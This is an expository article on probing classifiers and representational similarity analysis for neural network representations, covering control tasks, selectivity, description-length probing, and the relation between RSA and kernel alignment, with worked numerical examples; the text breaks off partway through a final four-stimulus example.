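# Baselines and researcher degrees of freedom in probing and representational similarity analysis

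## What do a probe and a similarity analysis each measure?

Probing and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are two methods for finding out what information an artificial neural network carries in its internal activity. The network is a chain of layers, each containing many simple units. When it processes a word, a sentence or an image, each unit takes on a number called its activation, which is computed from the activations in the previous layer. A *representation* is the vector of activations a network produces for one input at one layer. In the base version of BERT, a language model from Google, the representation of a word is a vector of 768 numbers.

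Such a list is hard for a person to interpret, but it can be pictured as a point in space. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe brain activity this way, with each neuron as an axis, its activity as the coordinate on that axis, and each stimulus as a point. A probe tests whether a classifier can recover some property of the inputs from the positions of their points, while RSA tests whether the distances between the points follow a pattern that a theory predicts.

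### Training and testing a probe

A *probe* is a classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the representation. Suppose the property is part of speech. The researcher collects words with known labels (noun, verb and so on), runs each word through the network, and stores the representation from the layer under study. The network itself stays fixed. The researcher then fits a classifier to some of the stored vectors and their labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used a linear one:

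predicted probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the representation, *W* holds one row of weights per class, *b* holds one offset per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training the probe changes only *W* and *b*. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because a probe must not alter the network it measures.

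The researcher tests the probe on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it, and reports the share it labels correctly. Accuracy on the training inputs would be a poor guide, because a classifier with enough weights can fit even random labels.

In one experiment, Alain and Bengio attached probes along ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and had each probe predict what a photograph showed. The error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. Part of that drop comes from averaging each channel over the whole picture to keep the probes small, which left the probe at the input with only three colour values per photograph. But the error also fell at almost every block inside the network.

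A linear probe can classify a photograph more accurately from a later layer than from the pixels, even though the layer cannot contain more information about the photograph's class (the data processing inequality). This is because probe accuracy depends on the form of the information as well as its presence. The pixels determine whether the picture contains a lion, but no linear classifier can detect it from them. After many layers, the network has rearranged the same information so that a weighted sum is enough.

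What may one infer from high accuracy, then? Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, treat accuracy as an estimate of *sensitivity*, which they define as

*I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)

where *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about the property *s* before anyone looks at the representation *r*, and *I*(*s*; *r*) is the amount by which *r* reduces that uncertainty. Sensitivity runs from 0, where the representation is no help at all, to 1, where it settles the property completely. A well-tested probe gives a lower bound. If it does better than chance, sensitivity is above zero, but a probe that is too simple, or has too few examples to learn from, will miss information that is there. Researchers have often read more than this into a good score. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found them taking it as a sign of the representation's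 "quality", of "readability" or of "extractability", often without precise definitions.

### Where similarity analysis came from

RSA comes from neuroscience. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) as a way to compare brain recordings with computational models. Comparing activity directly requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or voxel (a small volume of tissue in a brain scan). Comparing two people's brains, or a monkey's with a human's, raises the same problem. RSA avoids it by measuring the distances between responses to different stimuli within each system, then comparing those distances across systems. If two stimuli evoke similar activity in the brain and similar activity in the model, the two systems match on that pair. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*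 (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying idea to earlier work by psychologists who inferred the geometry of mental representations from people's behaviour.

Language researchers also took up RSA because a probe works best when the target is a class label or a number, and linguists care about structured objects such as syntax trees. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, point out that predicting a whole tree from activations would take a complicated model, perhaps as hard to understand as the network itself. RSA only needs a measure of how similar two trees are, such as the number of fragments they share. It also doesn't require training a classifier. Belinkov describes methods of this kind as a "parameter-less probing classifier" and notes that they avoid some of the uncertainty about what a probe has learned.

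### Hypothesis-driven RSA, step by step

In *hypothesis-driven RSA*, one of the two sets of distances comes from a theory. The procedure has four steps.

The researcher first chooses a *stimulus set*, the inputs on which the analysis runs.

The second step is to compute the network's *dissimilarity matrix* (often abbreviated RDM), the table of distances between the representations of every pair of stimuli. This requires a *distance measure*, a rule that turns two representations into one number. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two representations. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two vectors but not on their lengths.

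Third, the researcher builds a *hypothesis matrix*, a dissimilarity matrix over the same stimuli that contains the distances a theory predicts. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, built one for part of speech. Two words get distance 0 if they share a part of speech and 1 if they do not. The entries can also be graded. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small language models on an artificial language of colours and shapes, and entered 2, 1 or 0 for each pair according to the number of attributes in common. (Their matrices hold similarities instead of distances, which makes no difference to the logic.)

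In the last step, the researcher correlates the two matrices across pairs of stimuli. This correlation is the *RSA score*. It uses only the entries above the diagonal. The entries below repeat them, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and the diagonal entries are always zero, because each is the distance of a stimulus from itself. That leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* stimuli. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which compares speech models with one another, uses 500 stimuli and so has 124,750 pairs.

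### A worked example with four words

Take two nouns, *cat* and *elephant*, and two verbs, *eat* and *celebrate*, and suppose that a network with only two units in its layer produces these (invented) representations:

- *cat* = (1, 1)
- *elephant* = (4, 1)
- *eat* = (1, 5)
- *celebrate* = (4, 5)

Four words make six pairs. The table gives the Euclidean distance for each pair and the matching entries in two hypothesis matrices, one for part of speech and one for word length (short or long).

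| Pair | Distance in the network | Part of speech | Word length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* – *elephant* | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| *eat* – *celebrate* | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| *cat* – *eat* | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| *elephant* – *celebrate* | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| *cat* – *celebrate* | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| *elephant* – *eat* | 5 | 1 | 1 |

To get the RSA score for part of speech, correlate the second column with the third. The network distances average 4, so their deviations from the mean are −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The hypothesis entries average 2/3, and their deviations are −2/3 twice and 1/3 four times. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding up gives 2. The squared deviations add up to 4 for the network and 4/3 for the hypothesis. Pearson's correlation is therefore

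2 / √(4 × 4/3) ≈ 0.87

The score is below 1 because some noun–verb distances are 4 and others are 5, whereas the hypothesis has a single value for all of them.

The score for word length is exactly 0, because the two pairs of equal length are 4 apart and the four pairs of unequal length are also 4 apart on average. But the vectors do encode length, since the first coordinate is 1 for both short words and 4 for both long ones. A linear classifier can sort the words by length without error using only the first coordinate, or by part of speech using only the second. (Four words are too few to train a real probe and hold any out.) So a linear probe could recover both properties equally well, but the RSA score is 0.87 for part of speech and 0 for length.

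The gap arises because a probe can give weight to the one direction in which the classes differ and disregard the rest, while the distance between two points depends on every direction. Here, the larger spread along the part-of-speech axis outweighs the smaller spread along the length axis. Chrupała and Alishahi expect the same in real networks, where a probe may predict sentence length very accurately from a representation while the RSA score for length stays low, because the representation encodes so much else. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, large distances between categories indicate sensitivity to the category, and small distances within categories indicate *invariance*, a lack of response to other differences. High probe accuracy requires only sensitivity, while a high RSA score for a 0/1 hypothesis matrix also requires invariance.

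The absolute size of an RSA score is therefore hard to interpret. Papadimitriou and Prince do not expect high values from their part-of-speech matrix, since a value near 1 would mean that the vectors encode almost nothing but that relation. They compare scores across hypotheses and stages of training. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, likewise interpret only the difference between the scores of competing hypotheses.

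The example also shows why the diagonal has to be left out. Including all sixteen cells of each matrix raises the score for word length from 0 to 0.53, purely because every word is at distance zero from itself in both matrices. The score for part of speech falls to 0.80, so most of the difference between the two hypotheses' scores disappears.

Neither method shows that the network uses the information. Belinkov makes this point about probes, and Pohl and colleagues make it about neuroscience in general: to show that later processing uses a piece of information, an experimenter ideally has to intervene on the activity and see what changes.

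### Baselines and open choices

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probing score of 87.8 is high or low. Answering that requires a comparison, as it does for an RSA score of 0.87. A *baseline* is a score from a comparison case in which the researcher has removed something that could explain the result, such as the true labels or the network's training. If the baseline is as high as the real score, what the researcher removed cannot have produced the real score. The main baselines are control tasks, which give each word type a random label; permutation tests, which shuffle the pairing of stimuli and labels; and untrained networks, which have the same architecture but random weights.

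*Researcher degrees of freedom* are choices in an analysis that are left open, have several defensible options, and can change the result. A researcher who sees the results before choosing may select the most favourable option without meaning to.

Both methods have such choices:

| Method | Open choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Classifier family | A linear classifier or a small neural network |
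| Probe | Size | Number of layers and units in the probe |
| Probe | Regularisation | How heavily training penalises large weights, or how early it stops |
| Probe | Labels | Which property, and how finely to divide it |
| RSA | Hypothesis matrix | Which property, and whether its entries are binary or graded |
| RSA | Distance measure | Euclidean, cosine or correlation distance, among others |
| RSA | Stimulus set | Which inputs, how many, and in what proportions |

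The two methods partly overlap, since a probe also needs a set of inputs and its labels serve much the same purpose as a hypothesis matrix. But labels specify only which words belong together, while the matrix also specifies how far apart the groups should be. A 0/1 matrix, for example, makes every noun equally distant from every verb. RSA also involves smaller choices, such as which correlation coefficient to use. For the four words above, Spearman's rank correlation again gives 0.87, while the tie-corrected version of Kendall's τ gives 0.82.

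Experts have not agreed on a convention for these choices. The toolbox by van den Bosch and colleagues lists seven ways to compute a dissimilarity matrix. Some are meant to handle noise in brain recordings and matter less for a network whose activations a researcher can read exactly, but several reasonable options remain. One eLife reviewer of *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* said the manuscript did not make clear when to prefer one measure over another, and asked for examples.

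The argument for using RSA as a check on probing is that RSA doesn't train a classifier. A powerful probe may succeed because of its own capacity to learn, whatever the representation contains, while correlating two tables involves no learning. But researchers still choose the hypothesis matrix, the distance measure and the stimuli, and could have chosen others. It is therefore unclear whether RSA avoids the probe's problem or moves it from the classifier to those choices.

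## Why is a probe's accuracy hard to interpret, and what do control tasks add?

A good score on held-out sentences means that a probe has learned something general, but doesn't show whether the network had already encoded it. For example, the network may already have separated nouns from verbs, so that the probe only had to find the boundary, or the probe may have learned the distinction from its labelled training examples.

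In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a representation is a *lossless encoding* of the input, meaning the input could in principle be reconstructed from it, then a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Different inputs then have different representations, so whatever labels a researcher gives the inputs, some function maps each representation to the right label. A neural network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough, and enough examples will determine which function to approximate. This holds even if the network under study has done nothing useful. The raw text of a sentence is also lossless, for example, so a strong enough probe could learn grammar from it.

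*Probe expressivity* is how many different labellings of the same representations a probe can learn. Testing on held-out sentences only partly guards against a probe memorising labels, because new sentences consist mostly of words that appeared in training. Linguists call the word *the* a *type* and each of its occurrences a *token*. A probe that can identify the type a vector stands for can memorise that *the* is a determiner and then label every later token of *the* correctly, even if nothing else in the representation distinguishes determiners from other words. Hewitt and Liang therefore compare probes to "craftspeople" instead of thermometers, because a probe's accuracy depends on its expressivity as well as on the representations.

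### Building a control task

A *control task* measures how accurate a probe can become through this kind of memorising. It keeps the real task's inputs and possible labels but assigns each word type a random label. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang used the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated for syntax. They drew one tag for each word type, with the same probabilities as in the real data. If *cat* is assigned "preposition", every *cat* in the training and test sentences is labelled a preposition.

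These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the network cannot have encoded them. To predict them, a probe has to identify the word behind each vector and memorize the label randomly assigned to that word. This works on held-out sentences because a word has the same label wherever it occurs. The probe can only guess the labels of words that never appeared in training, which limits control accuracy.

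Dependency edges need a different kind of control task. In the real task, the probe has to find each word's *head*, the word it depends on in the syntax tree (in "the cat slept", the head of *cat* is *slept*). The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so a fixed position assigned to a word type might not exist in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

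*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means the probe does well on the real labels and could not have done nearly as well on arbitrary ones.

### What Hewitt and Liang found

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of context-free word vectors, and took most of their measurements from the first recurrent layer. They trained the probes on up to 39,832 sentences. By default, probes with hidden layers had 1,000 units per layer and no regularisation. For dependency edges, they used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one; it scores a pair of words by a weighted product of their two vectors. The table gives accuracies in per cent on held-out development sentences. "Tuned" marks the settings they picked by hand with selectivity in mind.

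| Task | Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Part of speech | Linear | Tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
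| Part of speech | One hidden layer | Tuned (10 units) | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Tuned | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | Dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
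| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | Tuned | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The two default probes, one linear and one with 1,000 hidden units, differ by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as it learns the real tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo's representations are organised by part of speech. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random labels right. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control, so the real task required very little of the probe's capacity.

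Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help. On part of speech, it raised the selectivity of the linear probe but slightly lowered that of the probe with one hidden layer. It made a large difference for the bilinear probe. Smaller hidden layers and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) worked better, but only within narrow ranges. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity on part of speech but lowered accuracy considerably on dependency edges.

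Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes with those of ten probes that had a hidden layer. The more expressive probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often mistook the singular name *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined two separate cues, the final *-s* and the marks of a proper noun, into a category that the representation may not contain. They did not test this hypothesis further.

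The comparison between ELMo's two recurrent layers is harder to interpret. A linear probe tags parts of speech more accurately from the first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that probes on the first layer use word identity as a shortcut, since it is easier to recover closer to the input. (It is easier still to recover from an untrained network.) Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2 for the first layer and 65.2 for the second, so the probe is more selective on the second layer only because it does worse on the control task there. One could equally say that the second layer represents parts of speech no better and only makes words harder to identify.

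### Can a probe be too good?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task. They treat probing as a way to estimate *I*(*s*; *r*), the information that the representation carries about the property. The estimate comes from the probe's cross-entropy, a measure of how much probability it gives to the correct labels (lower is better). Cross-entropy has two parts:

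cross-entropy = *H*(*s* | *r*) + KL

The first term is the uncertainty about the property that remains once the representation is known. The second, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. A better probe reduces only the second term, so its cross-entropy is closer to the quantity of interest. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, and weakening it to make it more selective only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues therefore treat the mistakes on names like *Systems* as a reason to use a better probe.

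Pimentel and colleagues then conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. Suppose that BERT never gives exactly the same vector to two different words or to the same word in two different sentences, which is almost certain if one ignores rounding. Then one can recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would give the same result for BERT as for the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues therefore propose that researchers study *ease of extraction* instead, though they do not define it.

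This brings them close to Hewitt and Liang, whose problem also begins with a lossless representation. If the information is always there, the interesting question is how hard it is for a probe to extract, which a perfect probe cannot measure.

Pimentel and colleagues make three criticisms of the control task itself. It removes ambiguity, since *love* can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. No method can solve it better than a lookup table with no learned parameters. Selectivity also penalises memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memory. The last criticism seems weakest to me, because the memory in question is the probe's, learned from the researcher's labels.

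As an alternative, they propose a *control function*, which keeps the labels but degrades the representation. In their experiments, it replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word type. The *gain* is the information about the property in the original vectors minus the information in the degraded ones. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep probes on multilingual BERT and kept the best, covering eleven languages in all. For part of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for fixed fastText word vectors in only five languages. For dependency arc labels, it was higher in all eleven, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

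Some of the part-of-speech gains were negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish. In theory this is impossible, because one can compute the fixed vectors from BERT's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to probes that had too little data to learn this relation. So even the strong probes they chose to measure information partly measured how easy that information was to extract.

### Are the two controls equivalent?

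Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's original distinction with the same mathematics. They rewrite the cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = *H*(*s*) − *I*(*s*; *r*) + KL

where *H*(*s*) is again the initial uncertainty about the property. A low cross-entropy can come from a large *I*(*s*; *r*), meaning that the representation is informative, or from a small KL, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. With one representation and several probes, only KL changes, and Pimentel and colleagues' advice makes sense. When the representations differ as well, a single cross-entropy cannot show which term is responsible.

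Zhu and Rudzicz then subtract the real task's cross-entropy from the control task's. If the probe falls short by a similar amount on both tasks, the two KL terms cancel, leaving *I*(*s*; *r*) plus a constant. They derive nearly the same error for control functions and conclude that the two approaches are equivalent.

The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's are not. Each label depends on the word type, and the representation reveals the word type, which is why probes reach 71% to 93% on the control. If the representation identifies every word, no uncertainty about the control label remains, and the probe's cross-entropy on the control consists entirely of its own KL term. The difference between the tasks is then

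KL(control) − KL(real) − *H*(*s* | *r*)

The last term is the same for two lossless layers of the same network, so any difference in their selectivity must come from how much harder the arbitrary labels are for the probe to learn than the real ones. Selectivity measured this way reflects ease of learning and does not estimate information with the probe's contribution removed.

The experimental support for equivalence is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz scored more than 10,000 probe configurations by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations between the two were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this strong agreement because accuracy-based and cross-entropy-based versions of the same control correlate about as weakly (0.06 to 0.18). But with correlations this low, the two criteria would often lead a researcher to choose different probes. Belinkov nevertheless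 describes them as almost equivalent, theoretically and empirically.

### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a definition of the effort that accuracy leaves out. In their setup, Alice has the representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the representations predict the labels, a probe can compress the message, but Bob needs the probe too. The *description length* therefore counts the bits needed to send both the labels and the probe.

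Voita and Titov compute it in two ways. The *variational code* charges explicitly for the probe's weights, with a discount for weights that need little precision. The *online code* avoids sending weights at all. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, both sides train the same probe on it, and Alice uses that probe to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

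*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block of labels)

Here *t*₁ is the size of the first block (0.1% of the data in their experiments), *K* is the number of classes, and *p* is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct labels. A probe that needs many examples to predict well produces a long message, even if its final accuracy is high.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, test accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the control. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control. This method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 55 in the first and 35 in the second for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control.

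On the context-free word vectors beneath the recurrent layers, the control task had higher accuracy than the real tags (96.3% against 93.7%). This makes sense because a vector that ignores context cannot separate the noun *love* from the verb, but it suits a control label that never changes for a given word. The control task had the higher accuracy in eight of the ten probe settings for these vectors, while the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The ranking of the two recurrent layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed.

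Description length does not establish which of those layers represents parts of speech better. The table lists Hewitt and Liang's results for a linear probe alongside Voita and Titov's variational code lengths. The last row is the difference between two of their numbers.

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real tags (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 | First |
| Selectivity (points) | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
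| Code length for real tags (kilobits) | 85 | 103 | First |
| Extra code length for control tags (kilobits) | 385 | 509 | Second |

On both scales, the second layer scores higher than the first only after one subtracts the control-task score. Real tags are easiest to extract from the first layer, but their advantage over arbitrary labels is largest in the second. A researcher who calls one layer "better" has to decide which of these criteria to use.

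Description length still depends on the family of probes and the method of encoding them. Voita and Titov compared ten settings, all using networks with one or two hidden layers on a single task, so their results show stability over a fairly narrow range.

### The choices inside selectivity

Selectivity was meant to constrain the choice of probe, but using it requires further choices, such as how hard to make the control task. For part of speech, a probe has to memorize one of 45 tags for each word, while for dependency edges it has to memorize one of three rules. This difference may partly explain why selectivity is so much lower on dependency edges. A default probe with one hidden layer scores −0.7 there, which means it learned Hewitt and Liang's three rules slightly better than it learned real syntax. Harder rules might have produced a positive score from the same representations, so the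 negative score is little evidence that ELMo contains no syntax.

Researchers also have to choose how much accuracy to give up for selectivity. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe with dropout has an accuracy of 90.4 and a selectivity of 16.7, while the version that Hewitt and Liang tuned has 91.0 and 7.9. They gave up 8.8 points of selectivity for 0.6 points of accuracy, and either choice is defensible. The most accurate probes on this task had hidden layers, and Hewitt and Liang allow that a researcher might prefer one to find information that a bilinear probe misses.

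Belinkov describes a proposal to report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity over a range of probes. Readers would then see differences that are hidden when only one probe is reported, but they would still not know which control to use.

### Probe controls in 2026

Using control tasks is now standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing. It also recommends simple probes and suggests using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies the original method to two Pythia language models, with linear probes and one random label per word type.

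Control tasks need adapting for use outside word-level tasks. Belinkov noted in 2021 that it was unclear how to build one for a property of whole sentences, and a loose adaptation can fail to measure how well a probe can memorise. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning word types. If every input gets its own random label and no input recurs in the test set, memorising cannot help, so even a very expressive probe will score near chance on the control task, and selectivity will be little more than a measure of how far the probe's accuracy on the real task exceeds chance.

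*Cosine Misleads* (2026) seems to have this problem. It probes vision-language models for the answers to multiple-choice questions about images, and its control task assigns each question a fixed random letter from A to D. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the models' processing and below 10 at another, and the paper concludes that the higher figure is not an artefact of the probe family. But it tests its probes by cross-validation, which normally means that no probe is tested on a question it was fitted to, so accuracy on the control task should be near 25% for any probe.

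A better adaptation starts from the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with word types. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only the position's success rate.

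The study computes a separate selectivity for each control from AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes had positive selectivity against the shuffled control, with means of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes must therefore have used something besides position.

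Some researchers see no need for a control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of characters in a word, argues that memorising is not a concern because a token's identity does not reveal its spelling. I doubt this is sufficient, because the number of characters, like a control label, is the same every time a word occurs, so a probe could memorise the count for each word in its training set. The argument works if none of the test words appear in that set. The study also guards against memorising by using a linear probe with no offset. This limits memorising but doesn't rule it out, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71% of their random labels.

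Random labels also don't rule out another shortcut. A probe may succeed because the property correlates with something superficial, such as word frequency or length. Shuffling or redrawing the labels breaks their link to the superficial feature as well as to the property, so the control score stays low and selectivity stays high. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example. The nesting depth in a string of brackets equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can find the depth in any representation that keeps those counts. A follow-up experiment tests instead for the contents of the stack (which brackets are still open), at positions where the counts don't help.

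Some recent studies add a control built from surface cues. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests for WordNet categories, which group words by meaning, at 32 stages in the training of a small Pythia model. One of its baselines is a probe given only simple features of each token, including its frequency, length and whether it begins with a space. A second control replaces the members of a category with random tokens matched on such features, and a third shuffles labels among matched tokens. If a probe trained on the model's vectors does no better than these controls, its accuracy doesn't show that the vectors encode meaning.

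In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) requires a double control for probes meant to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark during training. The method is to separate the benchmark's questions from comparable questions that the model should not have seen. Any difference in style between the two sets would also let a probe separate them, so Braun asks for a control with random labels and for the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences, including character sequences, simple text statistics and the scores of an independent language model. Subtracting this classifier's accuracy from the probe's gives the "excess separability" of the title.

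In simulations without contamination, the result of this subtraction depended heavily on the number of features in the surface control. The test wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time with 96 features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. With the same number of questions, more features made the surface classifier harder to fit. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which left less to subtract. A researcher who added surface cues to make the test stricter would therefore have made false positives more likely.

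To fix this, Braun tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, using weights that add up to zero. The surface baseline is the same at every layer, so it cancels. In the same simulations, the false-positive rate stayed at or below 2.5%. However, the test no longer measures how far the probe outperforms the surface cues at any one layer.

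## What changes when no classifier is trained?

Control tasks estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from training the probe. RSA has no training step, so it needs no such estimate, but leaving out training also changes what the score measures. For a linear probe and a property with two values, the probe's score and the RSA score can both be computed from the same matrix, so we can state the difference exactly.

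### Two scores from one matrix

Let *X* hold the representations of *n* stimuli, one per row, with the mean subtracted from each column. Let *y* hold the labels, say +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, in equal numbers so that *y* also averages zero. The *kernel*, *K* = *XX*ᵀ, is a similarity matrix containing the dot products between every pair of representations.

The cloud of points is wider in some directions than in others, and one can decompose *K* into these perpendicular directions. For direction *i*, the eigenvector *u*ᵢ lists the stimuli's positions along it, rescaled so that their squares sum to one. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the sum of the squared positions before rescaling. So *u*ᵢ shows which side each stimulus lies on, and λᵢ shows how widely the stimuli spread. The product *u*ᵢ·*y* is far from zero when the positions line up with the labels.

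A least-squares probe looks for weights *w* that bring *Xw* as close as possible to *y*. It can build any combination of the *u*ᵢ whose λᵢ is above zero, and the best combination contains each *u*ᵢ in the amount *u*ᵢ·*y*. On the stimuli used for fitting, the share of the variation in the labels that the probe reproduces is

probe fit (*R*²) = Σ (*u*ᵢ·*y*)² / ‖*y*‖²

The eigenvalues drop out because the probe's weight along direction *i* is (*u*ᵢ·*y*)/√λᵢ. The weight is large where the points are close together and small where they are far apart, which cancels the effect of their spread.

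For RSA, take *yy*ᵀ as the hypothesis matrix. Its entries are +1 for two stimuli with the same label and −1 for two with different labels. Comparing it with *K* by cosine similarity gives

kernel score = Σ λᵢ(*u*ᵢ·*y*)² / (√Σλᵢ² ‖*y*‖²)

Here each direction counts in proportion to its variance. The formula is a special case of linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses to compare whole networks. The paper shows that CKA resembles a score from an older method, canonical correlation analysis, except that CKA weights each direction by its eigenvalue.

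The probe's fit is the share of the label's variance that the representation explains. The kernel score is the share of the *representation's* variance that the label explains, multiplied by Σλᵢ/√Σλᵢ², which is the same for every label. A representation can therefore explain all of a label's variance even when the label explains almost none of the representation's variance.

Most researchers who use RSA correlate distances instead of dot products, but the two approaches are closely related. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA on squared Euclidean distances gives exactly the CKA score if one centres both distance matrices (so that every row and column averages zero) and compares them by cosine. Ordinary RSA skips this centring, which matters in the example below.

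### Why can a probe fit any labels?

Centred labels add up to zero, so for *n* stimuli only *n* − 1 of them can be chosen freely. If the representations vary in *n* − 1 directions, the *u*ᵢ form a complete set of axes for all possible label vectors. The squared products (*u*ᵢ·*y*)² then add up to ‖*y*‖² by Pythagoras' theorem, so the fit is 1 whatever the labels are. BERT's 768 units are enough to fit any labelling of 769 words perfectly, unless the words' vectors lie in a smaller subspace.

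If the representations of *n* words vary in *r* directions, with *r* less than *n* − 1, a probe fitted to shuffled labels explains on average *r*/(*n* − 1) of the variance in those labels. With 768 directions and 7,681 words, the average is 10%.

Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result for comparisons between networks. It applies to any similarity score that, like the fit of a linear probe, stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of a representation. Such a score is identical for all representations with as many independent directions as there are stimuli, so it cannot distinguish good ones from bad ones.

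The kernel score doesn't have this problem, because it has no weights to adjust. For shuffled labels it averages at most 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.045 for 500 stimuli. A probe on BERT would fit the same shuffled labels perfectly. (What counts as a score above chance is a matter for permutation tests.)

Because RSA trains no classifier, it cannot memorise a label for each word type, as the probes did in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. But repeated words can still raise an RSA score for random labels. If the stimulus set contains many tokens of *cat*, their vectors will be close together and they will all have the same label, whichever label *cat* was given. Using each word type only once removes this effect.

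### Four stimuli and two features

Suppose a layer has two units, and four stimuli produce the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Feature A is the sign of the first coordinate and feature B is the sign of the second. As in the earlier example with four words, a linear probe can decode either feature without error.

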